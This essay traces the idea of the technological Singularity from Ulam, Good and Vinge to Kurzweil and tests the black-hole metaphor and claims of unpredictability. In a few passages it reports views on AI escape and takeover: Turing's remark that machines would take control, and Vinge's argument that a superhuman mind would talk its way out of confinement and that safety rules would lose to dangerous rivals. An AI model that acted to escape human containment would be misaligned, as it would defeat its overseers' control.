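# The Singularity in techno-utopian thought: the black-hole comparison and the promise of uploaded, immortal minds

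## What "the Singularity" means and where the word came from

In futurist writing, the Singularity, with a capital S, is a predicted change after which human affairs would no longer follow familiar patterns. Most writers who use the word expect greater-than-human intelligence, probably in machines, to cause the change. They took the word from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for places such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down.

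Many believers welcome the Singularity. They are part of the techno-utopian tradition, which holds that technology will remove the main causes of human suffering and limitation, including death. Many are also transhumanists, who believe that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Their boldest hope is mind uploading, which means copying the structure and state of a brain into a computer so that the person's mind continues there. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes how artificial parts could gradually replace the brain's own, or a machine could scan the brain and load the result into a computer.

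The word was not originally associated with these hopes, and later writers kept changing its meaning.

### An obituary and an unbuilt machine

Histories of the term usually begin with *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary for his friend, a mathematician who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalls von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science as their interests changed. He then mentions a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live, apparently leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

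Ulam's account is only that one sentence, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. He gives no date for the conversation and does not say which of the two men came up with the word, though later writers usually credit von Neumann. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil attributes the words to von Neumann and interprets them to mean that human progress is exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal period. Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating. He also gave a reason to be cautious about his friend's forecasts. Von Neumann guessed the events leading to the Second World War amazingly well, but almost as soon as the war was over, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely.

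The idea that machines would surpass humans has a separate origin. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The statistician I. J. Good gave an argument for machines overtaking humans in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to leave human minds far behind.

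Good wanted this to happen. He opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought designers would first have to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, so he offered a theory of how the brain works. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuits. People would then never need to invent anything again, he thought, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

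### Vinge joins the word to the machine

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he traced his use of the term to a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. He first used it in print in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, and SF Dictionary's *Singularity* reproduces the central passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, which he compared to the centre of a black hole. He also complained as a writer that any story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress so that the world would be intelligible.

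In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge works around the same difficulty by leaving the event out. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) recounts how the characters, after spending time sealed in devices called "bobbles", emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They learn that innovations that once took years had been arriving in months and then in days before the record stopped. In an afterword, Vinge predicted that something similar would really happen within his readers' lifetimes.

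Vinge knew that he had changed the idea. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which SF Dictionary also quotes, he agreed with von Neumann that the situation would become unknowable. But he thought von Neumann meant this would happen because technology became extremely advanced, while he himself meant it would happen because technology created something smarter than people.

### The argument of the 1993 paper

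He made the full case in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, announced that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
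- A large network, together with the people using it, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, and Vinge's main evidence was that hardware had improved steadily over the preceding decades. He was also more confident because there were several routes.

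Vinge used evolution to explain why the result would be such a break. Natural selection has to test every adaptation in the real world, which takes many lives and much time. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals, and Vinge saw no reason they couldn't create still more intelligent minds, even faster. He insisted that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this standard, a century of great inventions would not be a Singularity if minds no better than today's remained in charge.

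Vinge took seriously the chance that the Singularity would never happen. He reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation where participants disagreed enormously about how powerful the brain is. A few thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted an estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could make the brain as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers. If they were right, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would get a golden age but no further progress. Even with enough hardware, he expected developing the software to involve many false starts.

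Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings so much economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This shows that the temptation is strong, but not that the outcome is inevitable, since Vinge did not look at whether governments have ever managed to hold back a technology they all wanted.

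Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would surely talk their way out, given years of the prisoner's own time. He called a mind that is human in kind but much faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also be better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years of a dog's life would probably not arrive at a single human insight. He also expected that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

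Little of this is utopian, and Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought extinction might not be the most frightening one, since minds equal to ours could become components of larger ones. He had hoped that enhancing people, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer than building machines from scratch, because people would at least take part. But he worried that enhanced individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and he was sure of little except that the approach deserved study.

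Vinge does discuss immortality near the end of *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly different version he published in *Whole Earth Review*. He wrote that if people could have their most extravagant wishes, they would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe could be made to last. But he thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that did grow might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it started as.

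### Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

Kurzweil made that marginal wish central. He defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge attributed the Singularity to the arrival of new minds, but in Kurzweil's account people merge with their machines, so the superhuman intelligence is largely their own. Microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries would add to its powers. The artificial part of a person's intelligence would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so most of the person's thinking would soon be artificial.

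The two men therefore describe the aftermath in opposite terms. Vinge announced the end of the human era, while Kurzweil promises a civilisation that remains human, with machines that "will be human, even if they are not biological". They disagree partly over the word "human", and Kurzweil's promise will not much reassure a reader who thinks being human requires a human body. But the disagreement is also substantive, because Kurzweil expects the new intelligence to grow out of people and respect its origins, and Vinge could only hope for that.

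Kurzweil calls the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says it will give more power to humanity's destructive inclinations. But his view is largely techno-utopian, since he expects the same technology to reverse ageing, clean up old industrial pollution and let people live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. He also describes himself as a "patternist", someone who believes that patterns of information are the fundamental reality. He argues that the particles in a person's brain and body change within weeks, while the pattern they form continues. If the pattern is what matters, a computer might carry it on just as well, and the Singularity could then offer a way to survive death.

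### Three schools under one name

Kurzweil traces the word in a single line from von Neumann through Good and Vinge to himself. Others find the history less clear. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the term only for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not progress also speeds up or tends toward infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had already divided believers into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), giving each a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

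| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds arrive |
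| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can find ways to make minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until physics stops it |

Someone can believe all three core claims without contradiction: that change is speeding up, that greater intelligence would make the world very strange, and that this intelligence could be used to produce more intelligence.

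The strong claims conflict with one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman machines to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The event-horizon school holds that this is impossible, because the forecaster would have to predict what minds smarter than any human will do. Yudkowsky uses the example of chess, where you have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. The forecast also conflicts with the intelligence explosion. Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improved chips, and there is no reason for progress to stay at that pace once faster minds take over the work. Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, which is between the intelligence explosion and the event horizon. The claim that intelligence will shoot up to the limits of physics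 is a prediction about the world after superhuman minds arrive, and the strong event-horizon claim rules out all such predictions.

Individual authors don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Yudkowsky lists Vinge under the event horizon, yet Vinge's 1993 paper starts from a hardware trend and describes a runaway process in which minds create better minds. Kurzweil, the leading name under accelerating change, also describes a cycle of self-improvement, and thinks it difficult but not impossible to see past the horizon. Yudkowsky was not neutral either, since he named himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion. His division is useful for spotting a bad habit of argument, in which someone defends the Singularity with an exact date and then, when asked what will happen on that date, says that nobody could possibly know.

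### The belief as a chain of claims

The techno-utopian version, the one that ends in uploaded and immortal minds, needs more than any of the three schools provides. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. Computing keeps accelerating.
2. Machines come to exceed human intelligence.
3. With their help, people learn to copy a human brain into a computer.
4. The copy is the same person as the original.
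5. That person need not die, because the pattern can move to a new machine whenever the old one wears out.

These are different kinds of claim. Measurements of computer performance are relevant to the start of the chain, and neuroscience to the copying of brains, but no measurement will settle whether a copy is the same person. Each further claim also makes the whole chain less likely. For example, someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent.

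Uploading and much longer lives may not require a Singularity. Engineers might copy a brain before anyone builds a superhuman machine, and medicine might lengthen life without any copying. Vinge told Lightspeed that people could probably live for a thousand years without a Singularity. But each person would still have only one body, which an accident could destroy, and a computer backup helps only if the copy really is the person.

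## What the black-hole comparison says, and how well it fits

Some futurists compare the Singularity to a function such as 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Others compare it to the centre of a black hole, or to the boundary around it. A writer who switches between these comparisons can make the future seem both infinite and hidden without arguing that it is either.

### Two kinds of singularity in mathematics

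The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it is undefined only at x = 0. The same rule applies on the other side of zero, where the function equals −1 at x = −1. A singularity of this kind is one bad point in an otherwise orderly function, and it gives no reason to expect new rules beyond it.

A mathematical singularity does not have to involve infinity. The function |x|, the size of x without its sign, falls to zero in a straight line and rises again in another. Its value never jumps, but its slope switches from −1 to 1 at zero and is undefined there. Mathematicians count that corner as a singularity too.

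The phrase in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann was "essential singularity", which is also a technical term for something much wilder. The standard example is exp(1/z), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/z. Here z may be a complex number, one that can include a multiple of i, the square root of −1. If z approaches zero through the positive numbers, the function grows without limit. Its value is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and has 44 digits at z = 0.01. If z approaches zero through the negative numbers, the function shrinks toward zero. If z approaches zero through multiples of i, the function circles zero at a distance of 1, faster and faster.

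Within any distance of zero, exp(1/z) takes every nonzero value infinitely often. For example, it equals 5 at z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik) for every whole number k, because adding a whole multiple of 2πi to an exponent leaves the result unchanged. As k grows, these solutions approach zero. The same argument works for any other nonzero value.

This would be a striking picture of history, in which almost any outcome is close at hand and the direction of approach determines which one occurs. Nobody knows whether von Neumann or Ulam meant "essential" in this mathematical sense or in its ordinary one. Both men were mathematicians, though, and on the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where one first knows it. So Ulam was at least willing to borrow from this branch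 of mathematics when he wrote about history. But his sentence about the singularity is a weak basis for a theory of what von Neumann thought. It was already in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, which he said he had written "in haste" to meet a deadline, and he printed it unchanged.

### The edge of a black hole and its centre

A black hole can form when a massive star collapses so far that not even light can escape from it. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape. If the hole does not rotate, the radius of the horizon is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the hole and c the speed of light. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, the radius is about 3 kilometres. The radius grows in proportion to the mass, so a hole with ten million times the Sun's mass has a radius of about 30 million kilometres.

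A traveller might find only empty space at the horizon, which is not a solid surface. The harm would come from the difference between gravity's pull on the traveller's head and on the feet. At the horizon of a hole with the Sun's mass, that difference is about two billion times the Earth's gravity. At the horizon of a hole of ten million suns, it is about one fifty-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, and the traveller notices nothing. No instrument on board could detect the crossing either. The horizon is the boundary between places from which light will some day escape and places from which it never will, so locating it exactly requires knowing the hole's whole future. Friends watching from far away see the traveller slow down, redden and fade, but never cross.

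Inside a black hole's horizon, the centre is a moment in the traveller's future rather than a place to steer around, so the traveller cannot avoid reaching it. In a black hole with the mass of ten million suns, this happens within about two and a half minutes by the traveller's own watch.

At the centre of a black hole, the equations of general relativity give infinite values. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down" at this point. In Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones compares these infinities with some from his own field, the study of long-chain molecules. Sam Edwards's theory treats each molecule as a worm that wiggles at every scale, which produces infinities. Nobody worries about them, because real molecules are made of atoms and stop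 wiggling at the atomic scale. Jones thinks the infinity in a black hole is likewise a sign that different physics applies there, which would be described by a theory of quantum gravity that nobody yet has.

The horizon and the centre therefore limit what an outside observer can know in different ways. Nobody outside can see past the horizon, but physicists can calculate what happens just inside it, because general relativity works there and fails only at the centre.

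### How the comparison changed

In a passage from his 1983 column that SF Dictionary reproduces, Vinge called the coming change as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The centre suited his claim that people's understanding would fail, because physicists' understanding fails there. Brand quotes a definition from the characters in Vinge's novel that leaves out the astronomy but still describes the Singularity as a place where understanding fails, where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

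Vinge does not mention black holes in his 1993 paper. He describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and says science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". His one image from physics is the shock wave that stands in a flowing gas in front of a blunt object moving faster than sound. The wave moves closer to the object as the object speeds up, and he says the Singularity likewise moves closer as people accelerate through the critical speed.

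The shock wave is a milder comparison than the black hole. Pressure and temperature jump across a very thin layer, and the air ahead is undisturbed until the shock arrives, because the shock moves faster than pressure signals, which travel at the speed of sound. But nothing becomes infinite, and engineers can calculate the state of the air behind the shock from its state in front. Taken as seriously as the black hole, this comparison would imply a sudden change followed by a perfectly intelligible world, which is a weaker claim than Vinge's.

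He explained the name more carefully in the slides for two lectures, *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) and *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The corner in |x| would qualify. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly, and where what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than before. Less knowable is a good deal weaker than impenetrable. He also allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose beginning and end people might still be arguing about. At that point little remains of the original picture except a big change that is hard to foresee. (He offered a third reason for the name as well, with a smiley: "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".)

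Later writers have attributed the event-horizon comparison to Vinge. *“The Singularity is near!”* (Krüger, 2021), a cultural history of the singularity, credits him with using it as early as 1983. But the famous passage from his column that year refers only to the centre of a black hole, and his 1993 paper mentions neither the centre nor the event horizon.

Kurzweil relies heavily on the event horizon, but he uses the other parts of the black-hole comparison too. He opens his first chapter by saying that a black hole changes the patterns of matter and energy "accelerating toward its event horizon", and that the Singularity is likewise transforming every human institution. Some pages later he draws a graph of 1/x and describes the point of apparently infinite density at a black hole's centre, which he calls a rupture in space and time. He then writes of an event that could rupture "the fabric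 of human history". But he insists that growth will stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity, and that it will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their minds. At the end of the chapter, he says that people cannot easily see past the Singularity's event horizon, and gives this as one reason for the name.

Kurzweil has not settled on one image since. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he introduces the term through division by zero and the infinitely dense centre of a black hole, then says he means it only as a metaphor for people's inability to understand such a radical shift with their present intelligence.

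### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The difference between the centre and the horizon became important in 2006, when Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, attacked Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. Kelly's central complaint was that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. It only looks as if it is about to, wherever you stop drawing it.

If something doubles every two years, its curve stands at about 3 per cent of its final height ten years before the chart ends, whether the chart ends in 1900 or 2100. The curve therefore always seems to have risen slowly for a long time and then shot up recently. If you extend the chart by ten years, the part that looked vertical lies almost flat along the bottom. Kelly concluded that the Singularity is a "traveling mirage" that moves with the observer, so it always seems near but never arrives.

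Kelly made the same complaint about the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Kurzweil's book. The chart plots great events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with logarithmic scales for how long ago each one happened and how long it took for the next to follow. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped some decades before the present, but when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, it seemed to show the Singularity happening now. Kelly argued that anyone who drew the chart in 1800 would have found the Singularity happening in 1800. This is largely an effect of the logarithmic scale, which gives as much room to the stretch from 100 to 10 years ago as to the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, so it never reaches the present, and events appear to pile up there.

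Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere along the curve, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", for much the same reason as Kelly. A straight line cannot validly be extended when time is on a logarithmic scale. He meant the chart only to show that change had sped up in the past. That is a fair defence of the data, but the title he gave the chart suggests a countdown to an event.

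His real answer was that the same rate of growth can matter more once the numbers are large. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed ordinary life.

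This seems right, and a parable in Kurzweil's book makes it clearer. Lily pads on a lake keep doubling. While they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, the owner thinks it is safe to go on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover everything and the fish are dead. The story does have a special date, but it is set by the size of the lake, not by anything in the growth curve. Similarly, a forecaster can give a date at which computers will match some estimate of the brain's power, but that date depends on the estimate. The case for a transformed world depends on what happens when machines pass that mark. Neither depends on the mathematics of singularities. Kelly was right about the curve, but Kurzweil was also right that smooth growth can bring an upheaval.

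Kurzweil replied that the name was a comparison with the event horizon, where densities are "merely large enough" to make it hard to see past, and had never referred to a point of infinity. His physics is imprecise, because matter at the horizon need not be dense at all, and the average density inside the horizon of a black hole with the mass of six billion suns is lower than that of air. But his main point holds, since infinity is not part of the definition of a horizon, and Kelly's own description of a black hole had conflated the horizon with the centre.

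Kurzweil added that seeing past a horizon is difficult rather than impossible. Black holes should give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, that may carry information about what fell in. He had already made this point in the epilogue of his book, where he noted that Hawking first resisted the idea and then seemed to accept it. Many physicists now think the information does get out. But it would not help anyone look inside, because a black hole with the Sun's mass would take roughly 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate and the information would come out thoroughly scrambled. The radiation also has no counterpart in history, since no information reaches us from 2045. Kurzweil relies instead on reasoning. He says people can work out what happens inside a black hole without going there, so they can also make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

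But this reply also makes the horizon a poor picture of a great upheaval, because a person can cross it without anything happening to them. The objection Kelly considered most important is similar. He argued that people inside a transition cannot perceive it and recognise the break only afterwards. He retold a friend's story about cavemen round a fire, one of whom excitedly announces that they are all talking, while the others have no idea what he means. The blog post *The event horizon is near* adds that, to an observer falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down, much like Kelly's mirage.

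The two men also disagreed about whether people are clever enough to start the process. Kelly pointed out that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but cannot build a mind cleverer than its own. Humans may not be able to either, or they may be able to copy their own kind of mind but not make one that goes on to make a better one. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees fall just short because they lack what it takes to create technology, including a thumb that pivots properly, whereas humans have already begun to model parts of their own brains. This shows that people can study the brain, but not that they can repeatedly improve on it. Kelly had also objected that superintelligence would not guarantee immortality, because selves might not be portable, and Kurzweil's reply does not address this.

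### Which features carry over

A comparison can be useful without matching in every respect. The question is whether it matches in the respects that futurists rely on.

| Feature of a black hole | Does it carry over to the Singularity? |
|---|---|
| No signal returns from inside the horizon | Hardly: no signal returns from any future date, dramatic or dull |
| Someone falling into a large hole notices nothing at the horizon | Yes, if the change is gradual, but then nobody should expect a visible break |
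| Inside, the centre lies in the future and nobody can avoid it | Only in part: the Singularity is also a date, but nothing comparable forces it to arrive |
| The traveller's time ends at the centre | No: believers care most about what comes afterwards |
| A breakdown of the equations marks the limit of a theory | Yes: a forecast that breaks down marks the limit of the forecaster's model |

We receive no signals from beyond the singularity, but that is true of any future date, including next week. The comparison fits better if the horizon divides people instead of dates, so that some enhance their minds and the rest can no longer follow what they do. Even then, the two groups could still talk to each other, which a real event horizon would prevent, though the enhanced would be hard to understand. Kurzweil imagines such a conversation between Molly, a woman of 2004, and George, a machine intelligence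 of 2048. George assures Molly that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would need to be enhanced first.

Some people now talk about AI as if society had crossed the horizon unnoticed. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon" and that the world so far was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. A traveller would report feeling normal whether past the horizon of a large black hole or nowhere near one, so the world's seeming normal is no evidence for Altman's claim. In physics, being past the horizon also means that no path leads back out, and nobody could establish that about society by looking at the present state of the technology.

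The black-hole comparison makes dated forecasts of the Singularity seem more certain than they are. The geometry of space and time forces a traveller inside a black hole to the centre, but no such law carries a society to a Singularity in 2045. Wars, shortages or a change of mind could all intervene. In 2005, Vinge did not treat the matter as settled. The USENIX lecture in which he explained the name describes four possible futures, only one of which is the Singularity. In another, civilisation loses its computers in a catastrophe, and in a third, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their time searching through old code.

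The comparison fits worst at the centre of the black hole. According to general relativity, a traveller who arrives there has no further history. This is compatible with Vinge's bleaker remarks about the end of the human era, but not with the hope of uploaded, immortal minds, which requires people to pass through the Singularity. Kelly accordingly describes Kurzweil's version as a "portal".

The strongest part of the comparison is the modest idea that Jones describes. When an equation gives an infinite answer, physicists suspect the equation and look for a better one. If a growth formula predicts infinite progress on a certain date, it is sensible to conclude that the formula will stop applying before then. Similarly, economists' models that assume people do the thinking may fail once machines do most of it. This is a good reason to distrust present models, but a weaker reason to think that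 no better model could exist. That stronger claim needs its own argument about minds and prediction.

### What the image does to readers

The comparison fits loosely, so it probably caught on partly because of its glamour. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, describes the name as "stolen from the spookiest frontiers of knowledge". Krüger finds an older attraction in the horizon. He connects it with the American frontier, a line between the settled world and the unknown that pioneers feel called to cross.

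Brand was more worried about what people do after accepting the metaphor. He thought any effective metaphor hides some things and reveals others, and this one hides the question of how good the change is supposed to be for you. People who believe in a horizon a few decades off, he wrote in 1999, treat what lies beyond it as unknowable and so stop thinking about it. They then see speed as glorious, and conduct that once looked reckless as "swift and decisive action". He did find some truth in the image. A black hole can stretch a falling traveller "like taffy", and he thought people feel something similar when the future drags them forward while part of them resists. A whole society might be pulled apart in this way, as some people move out of sight with the newest technology and others feel its pull without being able to see it.

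The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling feared the opposite effect. In a June 2004 talk in San Francisco called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", which Brand summarises, he said the idea made its followers passive. Because they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph", they saw no need to persuade voters or raise money. He blamed the infinity on careless use of the word "intelligence", saying that if you never define your terms, "it is very easy to divide by zero".

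The alleged haste and passivity can have the same cause. Someone who thinks that nothing beyond a certain date can be planned for may rush towards that date or simply wait for it. Both men gave only their impressions of people they knew, so their remarks are better as warnings than as findings. Sterling also guessed that people living after a Singularity would not feel that they were "post" anything and would find most of their world banal. He thought there would be several Singularities on different schedules, and that more would keep coming.

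## Whether anything can be predicted beyond the horizon

Some believers say that nobody can know anything about life after the Singularity. They don't need black holes to make this case, because there is a separate argument for it:

1. To know what a mind will do, you have to be at least as intelligent as that mind.
2. After the Singularity, minds more intelligent than any human will shape the future.
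3. So no human can know what the world will be like after the Singularity.

Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to explain the strong event-horizon claim in his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Vinge's reason, given in a 2001 interview quoted by SF Dictionary, was that the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

The second premise is close to a definition of the Singularity, so most of the dispute is about the first. The argument also has a gap, because the first premise is about what a mind will do, while the conclusion is about what the world will be like. The conclusion follows only if you can't know the results of someone's actions without knowing the actions.

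### The story nobody could write

Vinge came to the idea through a problem with his fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, he says he never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to receive such an enhancement. He once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge says he had extended a technology a little further and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

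By 1993, Vinge thought all of science fiction had this problem. Writers could once set the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now, he complained, even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to the posthuman age. He expected other arts to face the same problem. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once technology made such sights commonplace.

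In *Marooned in Realtime*, the survivors who find the Earth empty can only argue about what happened, and they consider alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. Joshua Raulerson's *Singularities* (2013) quotes the explanation that prevails. In this account, people could increase human intelligence by 2200, and the speaker guesses that by the middle of that century they could achieve any goal they could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, "but not what we could understand".

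Other writers also avoided showing the event, and SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes several of their methods. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), characters who stay essentially human watch from outside as the solar system becomes a giant computer. His *Singularity Sky* (2003) puts the event well before the story starts, and some novels end before it arrives. Vinge also invented reasons for it not to happen. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature allow superhuman minds only in the outer parts of the galaxy. *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) places *A Deepness in the Sky* thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the science-fiction site Tor.com, calls the Singularity "completely kooky" but credits Vinge's struggle to avoid it with producing "one of the coolest universes ever".

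The horizon did not stop people writing, but it changed what they wrote about. The problem is also partly peculiar to fiction, because a novelist has to supply a character's words and choices one by one, while a forecaster needs much less detail. Writing those words and choices is hard if the character is much cleverer than the author. A character who only thinks faster is easier to write, since the author can spend a month working out what the character thinks of in a minute.

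### What a weak chess player can predict

Deep Blue, the chess computer in Yudkowsky's example, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were weaker players than the machine, so they could not foresee its moves. But they knew it was designed to win, and they had good reason to think it usually would. The first premise therefore holds for the machine's moves but not for the result of the game.

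Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. For him, believing that Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

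His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot guess which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He can predict this without knowing the streets, or even where the journey starts, as long as he knows that the friend wants to get him there and is competent to do it. One reader replied that this is not strange, because a thermostat works the same way. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on.

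The page *Vingean uncertainty* gives this situation its name. As a mind gets better at pursuing a known goal, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. The page's example is an imaginary chess opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your prediction of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a good chance against RandomBlue.

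Suppose that in every position you unknowingly put 10 per cent of your probability on disastrous moves. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent, of making at least one of them. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them. Your probabilities express your ignorance about which move is best, but you also know that Deep Blue looks for the best move. So if Deep Blue surprises you, you suspect that it has seen something you missed, whereas a surprise from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

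This is easy in chess because everyone knows the goal. Nobody knows what a superhuman mind would want, and if there were several with opposing goals, a forecaster would also have to know which was strongest. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that people could work out something even without knowing the goals. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. But that guess would explain little about the machine, and a similar guess would explain even less about a civilisation. The argument for unpredictability therefore still holds in a weaker form: people cannot say much about the world after the Singularity unless they know what its most powerful minds will want.

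### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, listed 34 people, himself included, whom he had invited to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Yudkowsky. Good and Kelly were on the list but did not comment. Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved for two weeks to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group.

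Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This group mostly accepted that it could be done, and most often disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge had said that posthumans would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly and have sciences of mind to help them, he argued, they should be able to grasp the general nature of minds more capable than their own. He granted that a wider variety of minds, including uploaded humans, would probably appear within a century and might make the future somewhat harder to predict. But he expected only the usual uncertainty about the future, not a point beyond which nothing could be predicted.

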